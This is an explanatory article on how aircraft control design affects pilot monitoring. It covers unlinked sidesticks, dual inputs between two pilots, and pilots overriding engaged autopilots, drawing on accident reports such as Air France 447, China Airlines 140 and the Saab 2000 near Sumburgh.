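If unlinked sticks make errors harder to catch, the aircraft that have them might have more of the accidents a monitoring pilot could prevent. Wolfert collected reports from 72 national investigation authorities on jet accidents and incidents between 2009 and 2018. After exclusions, 40 hard landings and 129 tailstrikes remained.

Aircraft with passive sidesticks made about 31% of flights but had 47.5% of the hard landings and 41.8% of the tailstrikes. Their hard-landing rate per flight was about twice that of jets with linked controls, and their tailstrike rate was 1.6 times as high. Both differences are statistically significant. But hard landings that lead to a report are rare, at about one in 7.5 million flights, so the hard-landing comparison depends on very few events. Passive-sidestick aircraft had 19, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from their share of flights.

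Wolfert left out propeller-driven airliners, none of which had passive sidesticks. The counts also exclude events involving bad weather, mechanical failure or an unusually high workload, such as flying with a failed engine. These exclusions make the two groups easier to compare, but they remove some situations where monitoring is hardest. The tailstrike reports were often brief, and the study could not include tailstrikes for which no authority had published a report.

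The main difficulty is that most aircraft with passive sidesticks are Airbuses, so the comparison is largely between Airbus and other manufacturers. An A320's controls also work differently below 100 feet, where the stick commands the elevator directly and the aircraft trims itself slightly nose-down, so the pilot has to pull back to flare. About four in five hard landings with passive sidesticks followed a stable approach, whereas about three in four with linked controls followed an unstable one. In passive-sidestick aircraft, the problem therefore seems to arise during the flare. Monitoring pilots may fail to notice a late flare, but the flare may also be harder to fly.

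The pilots flying when passive-sidestick aircraft landed hard were also less experienced, with an average of 939 hours on that type of aircraft, compared with 2,660 hours for those in aircraft with linked controls. Five of the 19 hard landings with passive sidesticks happened on training flights, compared with one with linked controls. These accidents are consistent with instructors struggling to monitor trainees through an unlinked stick, but also with the simpler explanation that less experienced pilots make more mistakes.

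The shape of the aircraft also affects the risk of a tailstrike, since a long or low tail leaves less room to raise the nose. Wolfert found no significant correlation between tailstrike rates and the length of the tail section, its ground clearance or the pitch angle available before it strikes, and concluded that geometry does not explain the difference between the groups. But the comparisons for tail length and clearance covered only ten aircraft types, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Airlines may also give pilots of the most vulnerable types extra training, which would hide the effect.

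The reports offer more direct evidence about the link. In five of the 19 hard landings with passive sidesticks, the investigators or the monitoring pilot said that being unable to perceive the other pilot's inputs contributed. The other 14 reports do not include this factor.

### Air France 447 and the visibility of stick inputs

An accident at London Heathrow in June 2000 shows how an unlinked stick can hide an error. The first officer of an Airbus A321 pulled his stick back by more than 90% at 60 feet and held it there until touchdown. The aircraft bounced, its nose kept rising, and the tail struck the runway. According to Wolfert, British investigators concluded that the commander could not have known about the sustained pull because his own stick did not copy it.

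The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is a much more complicated case. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed displays became unreliable, and several automatic systems disconnected. The flying pilot inappropriately commanded the nose up, and the crew recognised the change in flight path late and did not correct it enough. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and all 228 people on board died.

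In its final report, as Wolfert summarises it, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, thought the monitoring pilot was unlikely to have known what flight path his colleague was aiming for. The flying pilot had not explained his intentions clearly, and pilots find it difficult to monitor each other's stick inputs. The investigators added that the aircraft's attitude is also hard to monitor at night or in cloud.

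A linked stick would have let the monitoring pilot feel the nose-up inputs. But he would still have had to realise that they were wrong before he could correct them, and the unreliable speed displays made this harder. Wolfert argues that passive sidesticks weakened monitoring as a safeguard, but does not consider them the root cause of either accident.

In 2013, Uehara and Niedermeier recreated a stall based on this accident in a simulator. The monitoring pilot could follow the flying pilot's inputs by holding a stick that moved with them. The researchers concluded that this could improve the monitoring pilot's awareness. But the experiment had only four participants, too few to estimate how often a linked stick would lead a crew to recover.

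### Airbus's reported objections

Airbus reportedly tested electronically linked sticks and decided against them. This account comes from *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?* (A33Zab, 2013), a pilots' forum post that reproduces what appears to be an Airbus text. The poster did not know the text's source or date, so it is weak evidence of the company's views, but its objections to linked sticks are detailed, and other studies can help assess them.

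According to the text A33Zab posted, the motors copied movements accurately and made it clearly easier for instructors to identify a trainee's movements. But Airbus sticks move so little that pilots under stress found small, rapid inputs hard to interpret. In abnormal situations, the flying pilot would also usually miss a small correction from the monitoring pilot. The moving stick could distract pilots from more important cues, and might injure a pilot's hand if a motor ran out of control. The link would also create new ways for the sticks to jam and bring back the shared point of failure Airbus had wanted to avoid. The text instead recommends lights, spoken alerts and vibration to warn pilots when both are using their sticks.

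Uehara and Niedermeier's interviews give little support to the objection that a moving stick distracts pilots. Most of their pilots found it neither annoying nor distracting, and one who was bothered by it at first got used to it after two or three approaches. Another worried about using the radio switch on a moving stick, but designers could put the switch elsewhere.

The objection about small movements remains open. Wolfert's pilots had to notice either a complete lack of flare or a full pull that lasted ten seconds, and neither resembles the quick, small inputs that reportedly troubled Airbus. A fair test would include errors of different sizes, and also unusual but correct inputs to show how often the moving stick leads pilots to intervene when they shouldn't.

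Simulator studies cannot show whether the benefits of a link outweigh the risk of new failures, because that depends on how often the motors and electronics fail and what happens when they do. The engineering body SAE recommends that an active stick fall back on passive springs and dampers if its motors or power fail. This would leave pilots with roughly what they have today, as long as the failed motors do not hold the stick in place.

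### Aircraft that have active sidesticks

Several manufacturers have adopted linked sticks despite the added complexity. The Gulfstream G500 and G600 business jets, first certified in 2018, were the first civil aircraft with active sidesticks, and their two sticks move together. The Embraer KC-390 military transport also has electronically linked sticks. The F-35 fighter has an active stick too, but it has only one pilot, so the stick gives feedback about the aircraft rather than a colleague's inputs.

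Russia's MC-21 airliner has active sidesticks. Wolfert quotes its chief test pilot, Roman Taskaev, as saying that the sticks make each pilot's inputs evident to the other and allow prompt recovery. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have linked columns.

Gulfstream's designers compared an active sidestick with a conventional yoke in a simulator. Ten pilots who had never flown with a sidestick did at least as well with it as with the yoke, and recovered from upsets about six seconds faster on average. But they were flying the aircraft themselves, so the study didn't test monitoring. Comparing accident rates for jets with active and passive sidesticks could eventually be more informative than Wolfert's comparison, because both groups would have sidesticks and fly-by-wire controls. It would take many millions of flights, because reported hard landings are so rare.

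## What happens when two pilots move the controls at once?

A monitoring pilot who intervenes may start moving the controls before the flying pilot has let go. Simultaneous commands on controls meant for one person at a time are called a dual input. Manufacturers have chosen different rules for turning the two commands into one response from the aircraft. Linked controls should let the pilots feel that they are in conflict, but several crews have fought over linked columns, apparently without realising it. All the events below involved two human pilots, and other rules apply when a pilot opposes an autopilot.

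### Three rules for combining inputs

Airbus flight computers add the commands from the two sidesticks and limit the total to the equivalent of one stick's full travel. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau report *Control issues during landing and go-around involving Airbus A321, VH-OYF* (2026) quotes this rule from the Jetstar manual.

The Boeing 777 uses the average position of its two control columns. The columns are linked and normally move together, so the average is their shared position. But if the pilots oppose each other with a difference of about 23 kg of force, a mechanism lets the columns move separately. They rejoin once the opposing forces fall below that threshold.

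The ATR 72, a regional propeller airliner, also has linked columns. They separate when the pilots apply opposing forces of 50 to 55 decanewtons each, roughly the weight of 50 to 55 kg. Each column then moves only the half of the elevator on its own side of the tail, and the pilots cannot reconnect the columns in flight. Designers added both mechanisms in case one column jams, according to the BEA's *Dual inputs*.

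Suppose one pilot's control is 0.6 of the way to full nose-up and the other's is 0.4 of the way to full nose-down. Counting nose-up as positive, the rules give:

Airbus: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

Boeing 777: (0.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.1

ATR 72: 0.6 on one half of the elevator and −0.4 on the other

The pilot who wants the nose up therefore gets a third of the intended command in the Airbus and a sixth in the 777. In the ATR, the two halves largely cancel each other's effect on pitch but load the two sides of the tail in opposite directions. The BEA warns that this can make the flight path hard to control and, at high speed, put critical loads on the structure.

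If one pilot pulls by 0.6 and the other by 0.4, the Airbus adds the two inputs to get 1.0, the most that either stick could command alone. The columns of the 777 and the ATR separate only under strong opposing forces, so they normally stay joined when both pilots pull the same way, and the pilots' forces add up. In a simple model where the column's resistance grows in proportion to its movement, a pull that would hold it at 0.6 and another that would hold it at 0.4 together hold it at 1.0. If the columns were separated, the 777 would average the two inputs to 0.5, and the ATR's half-elevators would move by 0.6 and 0.4.

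| Arrangement | 0.6 nose-up against 0.4 nose-down | 0.6 and 0.4, both nose-up |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus sidesticks | 0.2 nose-up | 1.0 nose-up (the limit) |
| Boeing 777, columns separated | 0.1 nose-up | 0.5 nose-up |
| ATR 72, columns separated | Halves at 0.6 nose-up and 0.4 nose-down | Halves at 0.6 and 0.4 nose-up |
| Either linked aircraft, columns joined (simple model) | 0.2 nose-up | 1.0 nose-up |

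Joined columns and Airbus sticks can produce much the same command, but they feel different. An Airbus pilot who moves the stick to 0.6 can hold it there whatever the other pilot does. A pilot with a joined column pulls hard enough to reach 0.6, but the column stops at 0.2. That unexpected resistance is the main reason to think that joined controls make conflicts obvious.

### The priority button

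When both pilots of an Airbus use their sticks at once, two green lights come on below the windscreen and a voice says "DUAL INPUT". Either pilot can end the dual input by pressing and holding a button on their stick, so that the computers use only that stick's input. A voice then announces "PRIORITY LEFT" or "PRIORITY RIGHT", a green light comes on in front of the pilot who has control, and a red arrow lights up in front of the other.

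Pilots do not always press the button when they take over. On 12 August 1991, an Ansett Australia A320 was about to land at Sydney while a DC-10 was braking on an intersecting runway. The A320's captain judged that the DC-10 might not stop before the intersection. At a height of two feet, he took control to begin a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The A320's wingtip cleared the top of the DC-10 by about 11 metres.

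During a near collision at Sydney Airport, the first officer knew that the captain was taking over. He relaxed his grip but kept his hand on the stick, and he was not aware of making any further deliberate inputs. But for about 12 seconds, the flight recorder registered different commands from the two sticks, and the first officer's were neutral or nose-down. Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation concluded in *Near collision at Sydney (Kingsford Smith) Airport* (1993) that these inputs did not stop the captain from reaching the attitude he wanted. It added that if the sticks had moved together, the first officer could have felt the captain's input and released the pressure on his own stick.

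The airline's procedures, which followed the manufacturer's, told pilots to press the button when the aircraft did not respond normally to their stick. The captain saw no need to press it because the aircraft was responding. This procedure works poorly for small conflicts, because the pilot has to notice that something is wrong with the response before pressing the button that would correct it.

In a more recent case, at Sydney in June 2025, a Jetstar A321 floated along the runway in a crosswind and drifted off the centreline. The captain, who was monitoring, called for a go-around, and the first officer began it. The captain then moved his own stick as well, and both pilots gave commands for six seconds. The captain pressed the button and said "I have control" only after the "DUAL INPUT" voice alert sounded.

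The ATSB's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* describes the captain's first movement as instinctive and inadvertent. The change of control interrupted the crew's procedure, and they retracted the flaps out of sequence, but the aircraft stayed within its limits. The captain said afterwards that it would have been better to announce "I have control" and fly the go-around himself from the start.

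These cases suggest that pilots move the stick before pressing the button out of habit. They move the stick every time they fly by hand, so a startled pilot can do it without thinking. To press the button, the pilot must also remember that the other pilot may still be giving commands, and an unlinked stick doesn't let the pilot feel those commands. Not pressing the button also accounted for the five incorrect takeovers in Wolfert's simulator study.

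The adding rule at least lets a pilot's stick work immediately, without the button, if the other pilot lets go. The apparent Airbus text that A33Zab posted treats this as a feature to preserve, because a monitoring pilot must be able to take control instinctively, with or without the button.

### Three kinds of dual input

In a 2006 article in its safety magazine, Airbus divided dual inputs into three kinds, based on why the second pilot moved the stick. One kind, spurious inputs, happens by accident, such as when a pilot bumps the stick. These inputs are small and brief and have little effect.

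Comfort inputs are brief corrections by a monitoring pilot who wants to improve the flight path, usually during an approach or flare. Airbus considered their effects minor, but the flying pilot does not know about them and may try to counteract them. The ATSB's *In-flight upset, inadvertent pitch disconnect, and continued operation with serious damage* (2019) describes a case at Melbourne in 2005, when an Airbus A340's captain moved his stick late in a crosswind approach to help the co-pilot. This made the aircraft harder for the co-pilot to handle. The aircraft touched down with its nose 15 degrees out of line, and part of a tyre came away from its wheel.

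Instinctive inputs are reflex reactions to an unexpected event, such as excessive speed or a dangerous manoeuvre. They are larger and last longer. Airbus found that the second pilot typically moves the stick in the same direction as the first, so the combined command is too strong.

The categories help explain why the flying pilot's awareness matters more than the size of the input. A comfort input is harmless if the flying pilot doesn't respond to it. If that pilot mistakes its effect for a gust and corrects for it, the two may start working against each other, and neither has the information needed to stop.

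### Alerts that pilots can miss

On 12 May 2010, Afriqiyah Airways flight 771, an A330 from Johannesburg, crashed near Tripoli airport, killing 103 of the 104 people on board. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring. They had descended below the minimum height for the approach without seeing the runway, and began a go-around after a terrain warning. The aircraft started to climb, but the co-pilot then pushed the nose down for 21 seconds. Investigators thought he was probably experiencing an illusion in which acceleration feels like the nose rising.

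During the go-around, the captain also made small inputs in the same direction as the co-pilot's. They triggered no alert, because the A330 registers a dual input only when both sticks are more than two degrees from neutral. The Libyan Civil Aviation Authority's *Final Report of AFRIQIYAH Airways Aircraft Airbus A330-202, 5A-ONG Crash* (2013) suggests that the captain wanted to help without appearing to distrust his colleague. The investigators concluded that making these inputs distracted him from monitoring the instruments and left it unclear who was flying, which may have contributed to the loss of control.

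In the last seven seconds, a series of terrain warnings sounded. The captain pushed his stick sharply forward, and the co-pilot reacted by pulling his all the way back. Less than a second after his push, the captain pressed the priority button and held it for about three seconds without saying anything. The co-pilot kept pulling, but his stick had no effect, and the investigators concluded that he did not know this.

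The "DUAL INPUT" message was probably due at that point, but the terrain warnings had priority and masked it. They may have masked "PRIORITY LEFT" as well. Giving terrain warnings priority makes sense because hitting the ground is the more urgent danger. But the crew needed to know both that the aircraft was descending and that the pilot trying to stop the descent had no control.

The captain may not have meant to lock out the co-pilot. Two months earlier, crews had twice reported that the captain's priority button was sticking, once for four seconds. After the crash, an examination showed that the button took almost twice the normal force to press and was slow to return. The investigators considered a deliberate takeover, a muscle spasm and a faulty button, but did not settle on one. At about 180 feet, the button was released and both pilots pulled fully back, but the captain pushed forward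 again one second before impact.

The text A33Zab posted, whose origin is unconfirmed, also describes flight trials of ways to alert pilots to dual inputs. Pilots from airlines, unions and regulators flew an A340 and an A330 while an Airbus pilot made unannounced inputs on the other stick. The trials included tight turns, take-offs, landings, stall warnings and high-speed dives.

The trials covered three cues:

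- Green lights flashed when both sticks had been off neutral for more than half a second.
- A voice said "DUAL INPUT" if the conflict continued, and repeated it every five seconds. It had the lowest priority of all spoken messages.
- Both sticks vibrated in short bursts, produced by a small motor turning an unbalanced weight.

The pilots agreed that all three cues helped, but said the lights could go unnoticed, especially in daylight. They thought vibration was probably the only useful cue under high stress, and found that it did not interfere with normal flying. The Airbus pilot counted the dual inputs that went unnoticed, but the post gives no totals, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

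Vibration would have had one clear advantage in the Afriqiyah accident because a spoken terrain warning can't mask it. Under the text's proposal, airlines could choose the lights alone, the lights with the voice, or the lights with vibration. The Jetstar manual describes the lights and the voice. According to the post, the pilots also agreed that no alert could prevent dual inputs, but that one could make long, undetected dual inputs less likely.

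### Air France 011

Long conflicts also happen on linked controls. On 5 April 2022, Air France flight 011 was approaching Paris. The co-pilot was flying the Boeing 777 by hand, with no view of the ground, and became concerned about its bank angle. FlightGlobal reports that the BEA found no fault in the flight controls, and that the changes in bank matched the co-pilot's own control wheel movements. At 1,117 feet, with the aircraft banked six degrees left, he called for a go-around.

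The co-pilot's inputs raised the nose quickly, which surprised the captain, who was monitoring. The captain pushed his column forward to oppose the co-pilot's inputs. Both pilots then moved the controls for 53 seconds, according to the BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*. Their opposing forces separated the pitch controls for 12 seconds, and the roll controls separated briefly twice.

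The crew of an Air France jet told air traffic control that the aircraft was not responding. The National's *Air France pilots pulled in opposite directions in Paris landing scare* (2022) describes a recording of the radio exchange in which a pilot in the background says "stop, stop" and the captain reports that the jet is "all over the place". The pilots eventually recovered control and made a second approach without further trouble.

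FlightGlobal reports that neither pilot knew that the controls could separate. They could still have felt each other's force without knowing this. But they reported that the aircraft was unresponsive, which suggests that they noticed a problem and blamed the aircraft for resistance that came from each other.

The separation of the columns does not fully explain the mistake. It lasted 12 of the 53 seconds, and the conflict continued during the other 41 or so, when the pitch controls were joined and each pilot's column moved with the other's.

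One likely reason is that both Air France pilots were actively flying. In the simulator experiments with linked sticks, the monitoring pilot rested a passive hand on the stick until taking over, so any movement had to come from the other side. A pilot who is pulling feels the column's normal resistance, the response to their own pull and the colleague's push combined. To recognise a conflict, they have to know how the column should feel at that moment and notice the difference. BASI's conclusion about the Sydney A320 is therefore limited evidence about conflicts in which both pilots are flying. The first officer there had relaxed his grip and did not intend to fly, so a moving stick might well have alerted him.

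The forum thread *Dual Input* reproduces what appear to be the BEA's conclusions that the pilots' training did not cover the effects of simultaneous inputs, and that neither Boeing's nor Air France's documents covered them explicitly. The text suggests this was because people seem to have considered dual inputs a marginal risk on aircraft with linked controls, which let each pilot see and feel the other's inputs. If so, the belief that linked controls make conflicts obvious helped leave the pilots unprepared for one.

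### The ATR 72 accident

The conflict on an ATR 72 registered VH-FVR was much shorter but did more damage. On 20 February 2014, the aircraft was descending towards Sydney when a sudden change in the wind made its airspeed rise towards the limit of 250 knots. The first officer, who was flying, pulled back twice to slow it down, but the speed kept rising. The captain then took hold of his column, disconnected the autopilot and pulled, without first announcing that he was taking control.

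The captain pulled back on his control column and almost simultaneously told the first officer to "pull it up", and the first officer pulled too. Their combined pull raised the nose from about 4.5 degrees below the horizon to about 9 degrees above it in around a second. The load reached 3.3 g, beyond the aircraft's limit. As the nose came up, the first officer began to push forward while the captain kept pulling. The columns separated, and the two halves of the elevator moved in opposite directions. The forces damaged the tail, and a cabin crew member who was not strapped in broke her leg.

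The accident involved both cases from the worked example. The two pilots first pulled the same way and exceeded the load limit, then opposed each other and split the elevator. The captain did not announce that he had control until five or six seconds after he took hold of the column. Maintenance engineers did not find the damage, and the aircraft made 13 more flights before anyone noticed it.

The ATSB found no indication that either pilot knew the other was moving the controls, even though the captain had just told the first officer to pull. Both said the aircraft had felt "heavy" and had not responded as they expected. The investigators partly blamed the design, because the ATR's pitch controls are flexible enough that little of one pilot's movement reaches the other's hands, and the aircraft had no light or sound to indicate a dual input. A mechanical link therefore does not guarantee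 a useful cue, since how much a pilot can feel depends on how stiff the link is.

The investigators also argued that when both pilots use the controls, this flexibility changes how the aircraft handles and could make it difficult to fly. The manufacturer told the ATSB that this was not a specific problem, that designers of all large airliners assume one flying pilot, and that standard procedures exist to prevent dual inputs. Yet ATR's safety briefing *Prevent dual inputs* calls them "a frequent occurrence".

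Evidence suggests that procedures were not enough. None of the pitch-control separations that the ATSB (2016) learned of on other ATR flights had resulted from a jam. The investigators eventually heard of at least three others in which pilots opposing each other had triggered the separation mechanism, which was meant to help pilots when a control was blocked.

The European design standard requires controls strong enough to withstand force from two pilots, but does not require designers to consider whether the aircraft remains controllable. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said that better training should come first. The ATSB (2019) agreed that training would probably help, but pointed out that it would not change how vulnerable an aircraft is when a dual input occurs. The ATSB recommended that EASA review the standard.

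Another ATR 72 had a similar conflict the day before the Air France incident. An Air Tahiti crew encountered a sudden change of wind while landing at Hiva Oa in French Polynesia, and the captain began moving the controls while the co-pilot was also moving them. The dual input lasted about ten seconds and continued after the captain announced he was taking control. In this case, in the VH-FVR accident and on Air France 011, the captain was monitoring and reacted to what seemed an imminent danger. One lesson the BEA draws from these events is that captains tend to act by reflex. It explains that on aircraft with conventional controls, preventing dual input relies on a spoken announcement, which pilots may omit or miss in such situations.

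### How often dual inputs happen

After the 2022 incident, Air France searched the flight data from its Boeing 777s and 787s for moments in manual flight when both pilots applied pitch force to the controls for more than a second. In 2022, its 777s had about 0.40 such events per 1,000 flights. The BEA considers this similar to the rate on the airline's Airbuses, which was 0.44 per 1,000 flights.

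However, the 777 figure comes from flight data, while the Airbus figure counts only events that crews reported, and they do not report every event, so the true Airbus rate may be higher. The thresholds may also differ, since Air France looked for force on the columns, while the Airbus alert responds to stick movement. The comparison shows that dual inputs also occur with linked controls, but it cannot show that linking the controls makes no difference to how often they occur.

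ATR found 30 dual inputs in a sample of 53,271 flights, or about 0.56 per 1,000 flights. The pilots opposed each other in 25 of them, whereas Airbus had found that instinctive inputs typically go in the same direction. Twenty-five of the 30 happened on final approach, where a monitoring pilot has little time to speak before acting.

Most conflicts on the 777 seem to have been mild. They typically occurred during take-off or the flare, when the flying pilot began a movement and the monitoring pilot briefly added to it or opposed it. Air France reviewed five years of data and found no other case in which the columns had separated. This could be because pilots usually feel the other's input and let go, or because the corrections were short and would have ended anyway.

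Pilots reported a smaller share of dual inputs on the 777 than on the Airbuses. The BEA attributes this to the Airbus alert, which makes crews aware of a dual input and encourages them to report it. The 777 crews may have felt the conflict and thought it too minor to report, or they may not have noticed it. Asking crews soon after the recorder registers a dual input would help distinguish between these explanations.

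## What happens when a pilot and an autopilot oppose each other?

An override is a command a person applies against automation that is still engaged. When two pilots push linked columns in opposite directions, both are acting on the elevator. An autopilot can also move the trim, so it may keep opposing a pilot who has already forced the elevator the other way. In the worst of the events below, the trim did more harm than the resistance in the column.

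### What a designer can make the autopilot do

When a pilot overrides an autopilot, the autopilot can disconnect, yield while staying engaged, or resist. Most designs combine these responses. The motor that moves the column has limited strength, so the pilot feels resistance at first and can then overpower it. On the Saab 2000, a regional turboprop, this takes about 11 kg of extra force in pitch. Some autopilots disconnect at roughly that point, while others stay engaged and take over again as soon as the pilot lets go.

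An autopilot that nobody could overpower would be dangerous if it failed. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined autopilot designs after a Saab 2000 nearly flew into the sea. Its *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) quotes the FAA as saying that it did not prohibit override altogether because override may be a crew's last resort after a failure or in an emergency manoeuvre.

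If the autopilot stays engaged, the designer also has to decide whether it can trim against the pilot. A single engaged autopilot cannot do this on the Boeing 747, 757 and 767, but it could on the Saab 2000 and early versions of the Airbus A300.

### How opposing trim builds up

In normal automatic flight, if the elevator has to stay deflected for more than a moment, the autopilot trims the stabiliser until the elevator can return to neutral.

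Suppose the autopilot is set to climb, but the pilot wants to descend and pushes the column hard enough to overpower the autopilot's motor. The elevator pushes the nose down, and the aircraft falls below the autopilot's target path. The autopilot then commands the nose up. It can't move the elevator, but it can still tilt the stabiliser. As the stabiliser raises the nose, the pilot pushes harder to hold it down, and the autopilot tilts the stabiliser further.

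For a while, the pilot's elevator input and the autopilot's stabiliser trim roughly cancel, and the flight path looks almost normal. The column feels heavy but does not show how far the stabiliser has moved. Eventually the elevator can no longer counter the stabiliser, which is much more powerful. On the A300-600, the stabiliser and its elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone.

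Disconnecting the autopilot at this stage stops the trim from getting worse but leaves the stabiliser where it is, so the nose rises sharply if the pilot eases forward pressure on the controls.

### China Airlines 140

A pilot and an autopilot opposed each other on a China Airlines A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, on the night of 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. He pushed the column forward to return to the path.

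Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably to help regain the path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots tried to climb. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), from Japan's transport ministry, could not establish which pilot had engaged them. It does show how the two commands diverged:

| Time since the autopilots engaged | Stabiliser | Elevator | Event |
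|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.3° nose-up | 3.5° nose-down | First officer is pushing the column |
| About 20 s | 12.3° nose-up (limit) | 8.5° nose-down | Aircraft is descending through about 880 feet |
| 31 s | 12.3° nose-up | Still nose-down | First officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 39 s | 12.3° nose-up | 9.9° nose-down | Stall protection automatically adds thrust |
| 45 s | 12.3° nose-up | Column pushed to its limit | Captain takes control |

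The investigators took three sounds on the cockpit recording to be the first officer pressing his trim switch, presumably to relieve the force on the column. The switch had no effect while an autopilot was engaged. After disconnecting the autopilots, he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

The captain was also surprised by the force on the column. He first reduced thrust to continue the approach, then increased it to go around. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. The captain had used the trim switch only in short bursts, so the investigators concluded that he did not know the stabiliser's position.

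The cockpit had two visual signs of the trim, an indicator and a pair of wheels that turned with the stabiliser. Both were on the central pedestal, outside the pilots' view as they looked ahead, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus originally designed a sound to play whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought a continuous sound would have alerted the crew to the problem.

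According to the FAA's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, a push of more than 15 kg disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in land or go-around mode. The manual warned that overriding the autopilot in those two modes was dangerous, but also described override as a protection if the autopilot behaved abnormally. The Japanese investigators thought pilots could read this as both prohibiting and recommending override.

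Airbus already knew about the hazard. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews of A300s and an A310 had pushed against the autopilot and ended up with the stabiliser far out of trim. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, the autopilot disconnected with the trim near its limit. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, and the aircraft climbed and stalled four times before the crew recovered.

In June 1993, Airbus issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot applied enough force to the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when its flight computers next needed repair. None of them needed repair before the accident ten months later. The first officer was opposing the autopilot well above 400 feet, and the investigators concluded that the modification would have prevented the extreme trim. French and American regulators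 made changes to the autopilot compulsory later in 1994.

### The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh

At Nagoya, the first officer eventually disconnected the autopilots. Twenty years later, the pilots of Saab 2000 G-LGNO opposed their autopilot for about two and a half minutes without disconnecting it, because they believed it was already off.

On 15 December 2014, lightning struck an aircraft after its pilots had abandoned an approach to Sumburgh in Shetland. The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet when the lightning struck, and the commander then began pulling on the control column. He expected the strike to disconnect the autopilot, as one had in his training on an older type, the Saab 340. Both pilots later remembered hearing the disconnection tone immediately after the strike, but the flight recorder shows that the autopilot stayed engaged.

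As the aircraft climbed above 2,000 feet, the autopilot trimmed nose-down to bring it back. The Saab 2000's stabiliser is fixed, so its trim moves the elevator directly, without moving the column. At the aircraft's maximum operating speed, full backward column commands 6.4 degrees of nose-up elevator, while full trim can command 10 degrees nose-down. The two commands add together, so leaving aside small stability corrections, a pilot pulling as far as possible against full trim gets:

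10 − 6.4 = 3.6 degrees nose-down

By 4,000 feet, the pilots were pulling with more than 36 kg of force and the column was almost fully back. The trim reached nearly 9 degrees nose-down, and the aircraft began to dive. The autopilot then disconnected by chance, because it briefly received invalid data from another computer. The disconnection made the pilots' trim switches work again. The aircraft reached a descent rate of 9,500 feet per minute and exceeded its speed limit by 80 knots before it levelled out about 1,100 feet above the sea. None of the 33 people on board was injured.

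The cockpit had displayed several signs of the conflict. The letters "AP" stayed green, and a flashing "P" and "R" showed that the autopilot was out of trim in pitch and roll. After about ten seconds of sustained force, cautions and a chime followed. The commander remembered none of the cautions and did not know what the "P" meant. The co-pilot saw letters on the display but thought one of them might indicate a system test. The aircraft manual did not explain that these letters could mean a pilot was overriding the autopilot. The AAIB attributed the missed cautions to cognitive tunnelling, a narrowing of attention under stress.

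Both pilots also pressed their trim switches early on, but on the Saab 2000 these did nothing while the autopilot was on. The commander told investigators he thought they would disconnect the autopilot, as they would have on the Saab 340. He had flown 4,640 hours on the Saab 340 and 143 on the Saab 2000.

The pilots felt strong resistance in the controls but wrongly attributed it to lightning damage. After the recovery began, the commander separated the two elevators as if one had jammed. The AAIB points out that pilots rarely fly against an engaged autopilot, so they may not recognise how it feels.

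Other crews have made similar mistakes. In 2000, ice jammed the elevator of a Fokker 100 near Paris. During the emergency, someone re-engaged the autopilot, though neither pilot remembered doing so. The ice cleared, but the crew kept pushing against the autopilot's trim and moved passengers forward to bring the nose down. The trouble ended when the commander turned the manual trim wheel, which disconnected the autopilot. In 2008, the commander of a Cessna Citation near Edinburgh found the controls "unresponsive and very stiff". A tripped circuit breaker had probably turned off the autopilot's indicator lights but not the autopilot. The commander believed he could not control the aircraft at lower speeds, so he landed at 193 knots and stopped 50 metres from the end of the runway.

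### The comparison of 22 types

The AAIB then compared 22 airliner types to see whether others shared three properties of the Saab 2000:

- Forcing the column moves the elevator but does not disconnect the autopilot.
- The autopilot can trim against the pilot.
- Pressing the main trim switches neither trims the aircraft nor disconnects the autopilot.

Each property removes one way out of the conflict. An autopilot that stays on under force is less dangerous if it can't trim against the pilot, or if a pilot who reaches for the trim switch disconnects it. The survey found several combinations:

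| Aircraft | When the pilot forces the column or stick | When the pilot presses the trim switches |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-wire Airbuses | Autopilot disconnects | No trim switches in normal use |
| Boeing 777 and 787 | Autopilot disconnects | No effect |
| Boeing 737 built since 2015 | Autopilot disconnects | Autopilot disconnects |
| Boeing 747, 757 and 767, one autopilot engaged | Stays on but cannot trim against the pilot | Autopilot disconnects |
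| Embraer 120 | Stays on and may trim against the pilot | Autopilot disconnects |
| Fokker 70 and 100, modified | Stays on and may trim against the pilot | Autopilot disconnects |
| Saab 2000 | Stays on and may trim against the pilot | No effect |

Only the Saab 2000 still had all three properties. The Airbus A300 and A310 and the Fokker 70 and 100 had shared them until regulators required changes. Airbus made the autopilot disconnect when the pilot applies force to the column. Fokker assumed that a pilot who feels a heavy column will try to trim, so it made the autopilot disconnect when the pilot holds a trim switch for more than 1.5 seconds.

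By July 2006, Dutch regulators knew of at least ten cases in which Fokker crews had overpowered the autopilot without disconnecting it. In April 2015, Fokker said it had received no such reports since the modification. This suggests that the modification worked, although crews may not report every event and Fokker gave no figures for how much the modified aircraft had flown.

Neither Saab nor the autopilot's manufacturer could document why the Saab 2000 worked as it did. Each said the other had decided to disable the trim switches.

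### What the rule requires

When regulators approved the Saab 2000 in 1994, no certification rule covered pilots overriding the autopilot. In 2006, the FAA adopted rule 25.1329(l) for large aircraft, under which an autopilot may not create "a potential hazard" when the crew override it. EASA's 2007 version uses the words "unsafe condition" instead, which EASA considers equivalent.

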